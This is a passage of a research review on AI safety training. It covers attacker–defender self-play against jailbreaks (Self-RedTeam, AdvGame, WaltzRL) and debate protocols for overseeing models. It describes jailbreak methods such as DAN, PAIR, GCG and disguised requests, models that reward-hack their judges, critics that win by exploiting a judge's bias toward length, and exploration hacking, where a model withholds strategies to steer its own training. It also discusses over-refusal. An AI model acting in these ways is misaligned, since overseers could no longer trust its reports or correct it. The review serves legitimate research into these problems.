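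Training on the game alone makes the model worse at chat. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate in an automatic comparison of chat quality fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. The full method therefore also trains on 30,000 ordinary exchanges, with replies that the model wrote before the game began. This raised the win rate to 38.1 percent but reduced safety somewhat.

### The safety theorem and the model that refuses everything

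Self-RedTeam is based on the theorem from the opening section that a defender at a Nash equilibrium scores at least zero on every prompt. In the proof's simplified game, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply, including any refusal, scores 0 or more. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A defender that chooses its replies at random can still comply with some harmful requests at equilibrium, as in the earlier game of disguised requests.

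A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, because it never scores below zero. Such a defender can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose a refusal scores exactly 0 and the attacker sends only harmful requests, to which no reply scores higher than a refusal. Then the defender can't gain by changing its replies, and the attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because the defender will refuse those too. Training could settle at this equilibrium and produce a chatbot that is safe but useless, because it refuses every request.

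The game includes harmless requests to keep the defender from refusing everything. Under the one-point rewards used earlier, refusing a harmful request earns 2 points and refusing a harmless one earns 0, so a defender that always refuses averages 1 point when half the requests are harmless. A defender that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2.

That incentive disappears if the attacker's disguises are perfect, because the defender then has to treat all requests alike. If half the requests are harmful, always refusing earns 1 point on average and always answering earns 0. Always answering is better only when fewer than a third of requests are harmful. Adding harmless requests therefore prevents blanket refusal only if there are enough of them or if the defender can recognize them.

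The theorem leaves out the extra rewards for format and faithful rewriting, which are not part of the zero-sum score. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as limits on the players' strategies, so the guarantee covers only attackers that stay within them.

They also report that the defender's rate of harmless replies settled near 100 percent during training, which they take as a sign that training reached the region the theorem describes. But their trained models still gave harmful replies to 21 to 54 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The defender had learned to handle the attacks its own attacker wrote, as KataGo had learned to handle its self-play opponents, but many other attacks still worked.

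Jaques, who worked on Self-RedTeam, says in the talk that the method reduces harmful outputs by up to 95 percent. The closest result in the paper is a fall from 6.3 to 0.3 percent on plain harmful requests, which the original Llama model already handled well. The relative improvement averaged over nine safety measures was between 33 and 45 percent for the four models that had already received ordinary safety training.

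### What a learning attacker adds

The clearest benefit of training the attacker and defender together is a wider variety of attacks. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, then had GPT-4o classify the attacks using a list of 35 tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3 percent of them. The attacker also kept turning dissimilar starting requests into requests for help with a disinformation campaign. Reinforcement learning makes a successful trick more frequent, and a frozen defender never learns to stop it.

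With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent of attacks. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6. That is a large improvement in variety, but still low for a list of 35 tactics.

*GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker against several different defenders at once, because this produced more varied attacks than training against one. During training, the attacker improved almost steadily against every saved version of the defenders. This looks like real progress, since an attacker that was only cycling through the same strategies would lose its ability to beat some earlier defenders.

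Whether more varied attacks produce a safer defender is a separate question. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, adding the same kind of ordinary conversation training to both. The table shows the attack success rate on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and on HarmBench, a test set of attacks that 15 methods had produced in earlier research:

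| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None added | 86.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Fixed prompts | 65.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-play | 53.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 86.4% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed prompts | 56.6% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-play | 48.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None added | 74.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed prompts | 50.5% | 8.4% |
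| Qwen2.5-14B | Self-play | 37.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 67.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed prompts | 25.9% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-play | 21.4% | 14.4% |

Self-play does better than fixed prompts on WildJailbreak with every model, by 13 points on the largest. On HarmBench its advantage is at most two points, and it does slightly worse on two of the models. The plain requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so the larger advantage there may be partly due to familiar subject matter.

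The comparison may also overstate the value of an attacker that learns. The fixed prompts appear to have been the plain requests, with no rewriting to disguise them. If so, only the self-play defender practiced on disguised requests. An attacker that disguised requests but never improved might have produced much of the same gain.

Both kinds of training also use single exchanges, in which the attacker sends one message, and self-play improved the defense against longer conversations only a little. X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns, succeeded against the original Qwen models in 76 to 88 percent of 50 test cases, and in 62 to 80 percent after self-play.

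### Separate models and rewards that are not opposites

AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, changes both the rewards and the models. It rewards the attacker only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, to avoid the problem of rewarding gibberish described in the opening section. Deflecting means talking around the subject without giving what the user asked for.

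The objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam. Suppose WildGuard labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. If the defender answers a harmful request with gibberish, it earns 0 points, halfway between the 2 for refusing and the −2 for complying, so the attacker gets partial credit. If the defender answers a harmless request with gibberish, it still earns the full 2 points, so the attacker has nothing to gain. Paulus and colleagues don't report results for a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so their experiments can't show how much the new rewards helped.

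They also object to sharing one set of parameters between the attacker and defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that a shared model may simply refuse to write attacks. The second worry has some support, since the ordinary Llama model did refuse, and they had to use a version with its safety training removed as the attacker.

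But Liu and colleagues show that a shared model can still become a safer defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles, with a setting that balances how strongly each role's reward affects the model. No experiment in these papers changes only whether the players share parameters, so the question remains open.

A round of AdvGame works like this:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and a judge rejects any version that changes the original meaning.
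2. The defender writes two replies to each remaining version.
3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair. For a harmful request it prefers the reply that deflects better, and for a harmless one it prefers the more helpful reply.
4. The judge then compares the two winning replies by the opposite standard, to decide which version of the request was the better attack.
5. Both models learn from these choices.

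In step 4, the attacker has to beat the defender's better reply, which is slightly harder. The judge, a larger language model, ranks a flat refusal below a reply that redirects the user to something safe and related.

The models learn through direct preference optimization, a method that needs no numerical reward. For a given prompt, divide the defender's probability of writing a reply $y$ by the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, and let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of that ratio. If the judge prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the defender's loss is

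$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of $g$ are 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in brackets becomes $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.626. The attacker has the same kind of loss, with its two versions of the request in place of the replies.

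Paulus and colleagues show that the game has exactly one equilibrium if the penalty for drifting from the original models applies and each player can set every probability freely. In their appendix, the ideal defender's replies depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the real defender sees only the attacker's version and has to infer the rest. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't account for this inference problem, which makes disguised requests difficult.

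### How AdvGame performed

The next table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam in tests by Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o to judge whether replies were harmful. DAN is a set of prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. The harmless requests are the disguised ones from WildJailbreak, and chat quality is the score on ArenaHard, another automatic comparison.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless requests answered | Chat quality |
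|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 58.6% | 25.0% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 14.9% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame | 6.4% | 7.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 41.0 |

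On Qwen, AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam and loses only a few points of helpfulness on harmless requests. On Llama, it refuses or deflects about 30 percent of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, compared with about 1 percent for the original model. It also barely reduces the success rate of DAN attacks, which latent adversarial training and circuit breakers cut to 1 percent or less on a slightly older Llama.

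Paulus and colleagues attribute the fall in compliance to the weaker Llama attacker. It is hard to disguise a harmless request so that the defender deflects it, and an attacker that seldom succeeds gives the defender little practice with such requests. Consistent with this, when harmless requests contained alarming words but no jailbreak-like structure, as in XSTest, the same Llama defender answered 88 percent of them, slightly more than the original model did. Adding varied harmless prompts in the jailbreak style is a known remedy, but the researchers left it out to keep the experiment focused on the attacker and defender.

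The comparison on Llama probably understates Self-RedTeam's performance. Paulus and colleagues trained the Self-RedTeam model with the public code, and it answered 72.8 percent of the harmless requests. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6 percent for their Llama model on the same benchmark. The retrained model resembles Liu and colleagues' results without the extra conversation training, though differences in testing could also explain the gap.

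AdvGame also used much more computing than Self-RedTeam. A Self-RedTeam run took two to four hours on four GPUs, while an AdvGame run took up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs of the same type. An AdvGame run could therefore use roughly 50 to 100 times as many GPU-hours, some of them to run a much larger judge.

To find out which parts of AdvGame mattered, Paulus and colleagues changed one at a time on Qwen:

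| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply on its own | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% |
| Current models write the training text | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% |

The second row is a better test of a learning attacker than Liu and colleagues' test. The attacker in that row still rewrites requests, but it learns only to put its output in the right format. Letting it learn to attack cut WildJailbreak failures by about half, but made almost no difference on HarmBench and none to the model's general usefulness.

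The other two changes did more damage. In the full method, the judge compares two replies side by side. Scoring each reply separately made the rewards look better during training but the finished model less safe, which suggests the players had learned to exploit the judge. The full method also generates its training text with a running average of each model's recent versions, and using the current versions instead made training unstable. At least on this model, these two design choices contributed more to AdvGame's safety than the attacker's learning did.

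Attack success rates can be misleading on their own. On Llama, a variant of AdvGame that used numerical scores and ordinary reinforcement learning reduced successful attacks to 1.5 percent on WildJailbreak and 0.3 percent on DAN, better than the main version on both. But it answered only 45.6 percent of the harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

Paulus and colleagues also attacked the finished models with methods that adapt to their target. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly, based on the target's replies. It succeeded on 45.0 percent of requests against the original Qwen model, 37.2 percent against Self-RedTeam and 7.2 percent against AdvGame. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find strings that are often unreadable, succeeded on 61.6, 23.4 and 25.3 percent, respectively. AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam is therefore limited to readable attacks,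 the only kind its attacker produced in training. These tests used each attack's default settings, and attacks tuned to a particular defense might succeed more often.

### Paying a second model to help

Zhang and colleagues' method, WaltzRL, replaces the attacker with a feedback agent that helps the conversation agent. After the conversation agent answers the user, the feedback agent labels the answer as unsafe, over-refusing or satisfactory, and suggests a revision if there is a problem. The conversation agent then writes a second answer, which the user receives. In one example, a user asks about legitimate ways to disguise a source of income, and the conversation agent refuses. The feedback agent explains that it is acceptable to discuss blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms, and the conversation agent then discusses them.

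The opening section gave the core of the reward scheme. With $R_c$ for the conversation agent's reward, 1 for a satisfactory answer and 0 for any other, the feedback agent's full reward is

$$R_f=\alpha\,\big(R_c^{\text{after}}-R_c^{\text{before}}\big)\,R_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,R_{\text{label}}+\gamma\,R_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if the feedback agent's labels agree with the judge's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if a program can read its output. The weights $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1. A feedback agent that spots a bad answer and gets it repaired earns 1 point. It earns 0.35 if its labels are right but the revision is still bad, and only 0.1 if the revision is good but its labels were wrong.

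Multiplying the improvement by $R_{\text{label}}$ keeps the labels accurate, but it also removes the penalty for feedback that spoils a good answer. The improvement is −1 in that case, but it can happen only if the feedback agent wrongly labeled the good answer as bad, and a wrong label sets the whole first term to zero.

Training has two stages. In the first, the conversation agent stays frozen while the feedback agent learns to label answers. In the second, both learn together. $\lambda$ also drops to zero, because most answers are good by then, so the feedback agent could earn the label reward by approving everything. But with $\lambda$ at zero, it earns 0.1 whether it leaves a good answer alone or interferes with it.

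This may explain why the feedback agent stepped in more often after the second stage on OR-Bench, a test of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The rate rose from 29.9 percent after the first stage to 43.1 percent after both, even though the second stage improves the answers the agent reviews. On ordinary requests, the agent stepped in only 6.7 percent of the time, so most users would wait no longer than usual.

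Zhang and colleagues presented WaltzRL at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The table gives the main results for Llama-3.1-8B. FORTRESS is another benchmark with both harmful and harmless requests. The safeguard is a separate classifier that replaces any reply it considers unsafe with a refusal.

| System | WildJailbreak attacks | FORTRESS attacks | OR-Bench over-refusal | FORTRESS over-refusal |
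|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 6.0% |
| Original model with safeguard | 16.0% | 11.0% | 48.7% | 11.0% |
| Two agents, no training | 19.4% | 17.0% | 18.3% | 7.0% |
| One model, reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 22.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| One model, reinforcement learning, with safeguard | 7.3% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 9.2% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on one model, using the conversation agent's reward, produces much of the improvement without a second agent. It accounts for three quarters of the fall in successful WildJailbreak attacks and nearly all of the fall in over-refusal on OR-Bench. The feedback agent contributes more on FORTRESS, where it cuts successful attacks from 22.8 to 6.2 percent. This result is stronger evidence for the design because the training prompts came from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench but not from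 FORTRESS.

WaltzRL also avoids the increase in over-refusal that safeguards usually cause. Adding the classifier to the single trained model made it safer but raised its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench from 11.9 to 20.7 percent, because the classifier can only block replies and can't correct the model's refusals of harmless requests.

The wording of the feedback matters too. Zhang and colleagues gave the untrained conversation agent a stock sentence based on the correct verdict, such as an instruction to avoid refusing. It still refused 28.2 percent of OR-Bench requests, compared with 18.3 percent when an untrained feedback agent explained its advice, even though that feedback agent often misjudged the answers. The stock sentence worked better for unsafe answers, so explanations seem to help mainly when the model would otherwise refuse an acceptable request.

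Training both agents together also mattered. When the conversation agent stayed frozen throughout, over-refusal on OR-Bench was 22.4 percent instead of 9.9. Rewarding the feedback agent for the quality of the final answer, rather than for how much the answer improved, raised successful WildJailbreak attacks from 4.6 to 11.5 percent. It also lowered over-refusal from 9.9 to 6.9 percent, so the improvement reward favors safety over helpfulness.

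### What the three sets of results can be compared on

None of the three papers tests WaltzRL against a method that trains an attacker, and their published figures aren't comparable. All three tested the original Llama-3.1-8B on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that 39.0 percent of these attacks succeeded, Paulus and colleagues 58.6 percent, and Liu and colleagues 67.5 percent. Because these results for the same model differ by as much as 28.5 points, the attack success rates of 4.6 percent for WaltzRL and 6.4 percent for AdvGame don't show which method is safer.

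The choice of judge adds to the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues used WildGuard both to train the agents and to grade them, so any WildGuard mistake the agents learned to exploit would also improve their test results. Liu and colleagues did the same for several tests, but to check for this problem they trained another model with a different judge, and they still found improvements when WildGuard graded it. Paulus and colleagues used different judges for training and testing.

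WaltzRL also depends on attacks generated before its training began. Its training set includes 10,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset built by collecting jailbreak tactics from real conversations and applying them automatically. The attackers in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame start from plain requests and have to devise disguises themselves. WildJailbreak's test prompts therefore resemble WaltzRL's training data much more closely than that of the other two methods. A developer who already has a good collection of attacks can use the cooperative method without training an attacker, but someone has to update the collection when users invent new tricks.

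Self-RedTeam and AdvGame use the attacker only during training and deploy a single defender. WaltzRL deploys its feedback agent alongside the main model, so an attack has to get past both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested WaltzRL only on fixed prompts and that adaptive attacks are stronger. A fair test would let an attacker optimize against the two agents together. The second agent might stop many of those attacks, but both agents began as the same Llama model and were trained with the same judge, so a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

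## Debate as a contest between two models

The judges in the previous section could tell whether a reply was harmful by reading it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions whose answers are too hard for the judge to check. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give a model accurate feedback on work that its supervisors cannot evaluate unaided.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models take turns arguing before a judge about where to go on vacation. The first model proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one model has no argument left that would change the judge's mind.

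A debate follows one line through the enormous tree of possible arguments, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. The hope is that if both sides always choose their strongest reply, the side that wins this one line is also the side that the whole tree supports. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single move in a game of Go can still learn from the final score which of two professionals is probably better.

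Neither model has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Because the game is zero-sum, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to answer honestly from the start. After training, a developer can use the model's first answer without running a debate.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

To estimate what debate could help a judge answer, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If a model supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, together they can solve the problems in the larger class NP. Adding a second model that objects to the solution lets the judge also answer questions of the form "is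 there a proposal that survives every objection?"

If the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can provably solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters gives the right answer. One such problem is playing perfect Go with a limit on the number of turns.

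Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 100. The right answer is 25, but the proposer says 26. The proposer must then split the range in two and give a count for each half. The counts have to add up, so at least one of them is false, and the challenger picks a half with a false count:

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count | Proposer's split |
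|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 | 15 below 50, 11 from 50 up |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 88–93, 2 in 94–99 |
| 94–99 | 2 | 1 | 0 in 94–96, 2 in 97–99 |
| 97–99 | 2 | 1 | 1 at 97, 1 in 98–99 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 98, 1 at 99 |

After seven splits, the proposer claims that 99 is prime. The judge divides 99 by 3, and the proposer loses. The judge only had to add small numbers and check one number. For the primes below $10^{30}$, about 100 splits would be enough.

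The challenger has the harder job because it must know which half contains the false count. This is easy for primes below 100, but for primes below $10^{30}$ the challenger would have to count the primes in each half, which is as hard as the original question. The theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem only as an analogy.

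### A flaw that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people on physics questions under rules like these. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that contained a fatal error somewhere but gave the opponent no practical way to find it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. If the debate keeps halving the range, it takes about a thousand choices to reach a single number, so an opponent who guesses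 each time has roughly one chance in $10^{308}$ of ending at a factor.

A judge might see through that trick, as Barnes and Christiano admit. The problem is worse when an honest argument looks just like the dishonest one. Suppose two arguments each have 1,024 steps, and each fails if any step is wrong. Every step of the honest argument is right, while the dishonest one has a single wrong step that not even its author can identify. In both debates the opponent says that there must be a mistake somewhere. Halving the argument ten times leaves one step, and if the halves are chosen at random, that step is the wrong one in only one out of 1,024 debates about the dishonest argument. In the rest, as in every debate about the honest argument, the judge sees a long argument, a vague objection and a step that checks out. Since the judge can't tell these cases apart, any rule for deciding them will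 either accept false arguments or reject true ones.

People can build such arguments without knowing where the flaw is. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if the answer is wrong, then argues that this claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, either the answer was right or the debater has collected many false premises, which make almost anything easy to defend.

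Even an expert opponent may not know which step of an argument written for a layperson is wrong, because the expert may know the answer from long experience, using concepts that don't appear in the argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only conclusions that the honest debater could verify with its own limited computing, and these cover far less than PSPACE.

### Writing the whole argument out

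*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the recursion from debate. The proposer writes out every step of the argument, the opponent names one step it disputes, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computing to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing. In the basic version, the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument gets.

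The method can also handle uncertain judgments. Suppose one model, the proposer, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study as badly flawed. It must also estimate how many human raters would agree, say 75 percent. If the opponent disputes this estimate, raters read about the study, and the proposer wins if roughly three quarters of them agree. The number of ratings needed depends on how much errors in them affect the conclusion. If small errors can shift the conclusion twice as much, the judge needs about four times as many ratings.

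Obfuscation fails here because the opponent can check every step itself. But the proposer must be able to write the argument down in a form that a person could check, given enough time. Nobody could submit an argument that tested every possible factor of RSA-2048, which would have around $10^{308}$ lines, or a full count of the primes below $10^{30}$, even if it were correct. Doubly-efficient debate therefore gives up the very long arguments that made recursive debate attractive.

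### Asking for probabilities

The next repair brings recursion back and changes the opponent's job. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a prover defends an answer, and an estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
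2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the original claim with the estimator's earlier figure. The prover gains if they differ in the direction it named and loses if they differ in the other direction.
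5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from there.
6. A human judges the last claim. The prover gains or loses the difference between this verdict and the estimator's probability, again depending on the direction it named.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes grow every round, so that the human verdict counts the most.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither model can identify the false one. The estimator can report that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is wrong, which gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them. It then picks a subclaim and challenges 90 percent as too low. Nine times in ten, the human finds the subclaim true and the prover gains 0.1 points. One time in ten, the prover loses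 0.9 points, so its average gain is zero. The estimator doesn't need to find the flaw, as long as its uncertainty about the flaw's location matches the prover's.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that keep a dishonest prover's gains small on average, using computing power comparable to the prover's. However, their bound on that computing power contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the splits have to stay small.

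A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but the estimator gives each one a probability of 90 percent and calls the main claim false. The prover correctly says 90 percent is too low but collects only 0.1 points for exposing a completely wrong answer. After a second split of the same kind, it would collect 0.01.

To rule this out, the protocol requires stable arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the main claim's answer has at most a chance $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing. If ten subclaims must all be true, $\rho$ is 10, because a 10 percent chance of error in each can overturn the conclusion every time. Suppose instead that the main claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies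 would have to be wrong to overturn this claim, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of how many studies there are.

An honest prover is sure of a reward only if it can find a stable argument whose subclaims it knows how to answer. The protection against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which is the safer error. The original preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version fixes this by using each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others.

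### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol on the Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that the protocol should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions into parts. The 2020 post had asked how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. That is harder than avoiding deception, which a judge can do by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes added that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in that post, and that its stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

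Irving agreed with the first comment. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case discussed below, suggested that the result should still be big news to most people who know about the problem, because many of them hadn't realized that obfuscation need only prevent true claims from being accepted. Pfau's point about safety is fair, but Barnes seems right about usefulness, because a protocol that rejects most long chains of reasoning will not help much with the questions that recursive debate was supposed to answer.

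A newer result strengthens the objection. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the prover labels each subclaim true or false. The challenger can win immediately by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in those labels. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, with weights calculated from the argument's structure. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support a claim, one mistake could reverse the majority, so the prover loses. If it says that two thirds of the papers do and the claim is false, at least a quarter of those papers must be mislabeled, and a random pick among them will find a false label at least that often.

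With five levels of such splits, each into 99 papers, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1 in 1,024. Checking everything would mean judging 9.5 billion claims. Honesty is also the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. The prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average over many questions and needs an estimator that adapts to the prover.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers, so fragile arguments would still take a lot of resources to debate. Barnes suggested getting around this with a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention an easier way for mathematics, which is to have a computer check the proofs and use debate for claims that rest on many separate pieces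 of evidence.

### Whether training gets there

These guarantees apply to debaters that already play well. The prover-estimator theorem allows approximate equilibria, but only if they are very close to exact. With five levels and $\rho=4$, guaranteeing more than 95 percent correct answers requires that neither player could gain more than about 0.0000024 points by changing its strategy, in a game where the last round alone can be worth a whole point. Training might still produce honest debaters without meeting this condition, but the theorem would not explain why.

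*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) was the first attempt to train language models on the whole protocol. It used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model served as prover and estimator, and larger commercial models replaced the human judge. The estimator learned directly from the judge's verdicts on subclaims, and the prover learned by reinforcement learning.

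According to the paper's abstract, the models converged to degenerate strategies, which either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no information. The detailed results look more like a failure to learn anything. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept answering close to 50 percent.

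This is weak evidence against the protocol. The main runs lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth one, or about 20 times. Brief runs with larger models did no better, but the largest model, with eight billion parameters, took four days to complete 120 iterations. Guan and Hou argue that the problem is a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, rather than a lack of scale. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a prover that can't write a coherent subclaim isn't yet playing the game. They also kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation.

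A much larger experiment had more encouraging results, though it used a simpler game. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The same model played a solver and a critic, and a weaker, frozen model judged whether the solver's final answer was right. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6, and stayed high for many more training steps. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 percent. The debate run used a quarter of the learning rate, which may partly explain why its accuracy took longer to decline.

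Stability also depended on a length limit that the researchers added by hand. Without it, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training, by default, probably produces a critic that exploits the judge. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

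A critic can also be too weak. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that don't yet know what will convince the judge. Every critic loses every round against a perfect proposer, so if researchers rate critics only by their worst possible score, a critic that never objects properly rates as well as any other. In one of the paper's examples, the proposer begins by choosing one of two answers and one of two arguments at random. One time in four, it chooses the wrong answer with an argument that a good objection would defeat. If the critic doesn't make that objection, the proposer wins and keeps giving the same wrong answer forever. Lechner and colleagues therefore score the critic by regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided.

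### What a safety case would need

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, in this case an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
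2. At such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

Debate theory mostly supports the second part. The experiments relate to the first part, and so far they show either no learning or a balance that depended on a word limit.

Buhl and colleagues are especially concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, and training could then converge even though the debaters haven't found the best play. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, and nobody knows how to get it. One suggestion is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further.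 If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, the prover probably wasn't holding back. But the reward may also stay high because the estimator got stuck, as some of KataGo's attackers did.

The case also assumes that human verdicts are reliable enough. Lechner and colleagues show that each wrong verdict in debate can add as many mistakes as the learner would make on the whole problem with a perfect judge, whereas in ordinary online learning each wrong label adds only about one. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines.

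### Paying the debaters to cooperate

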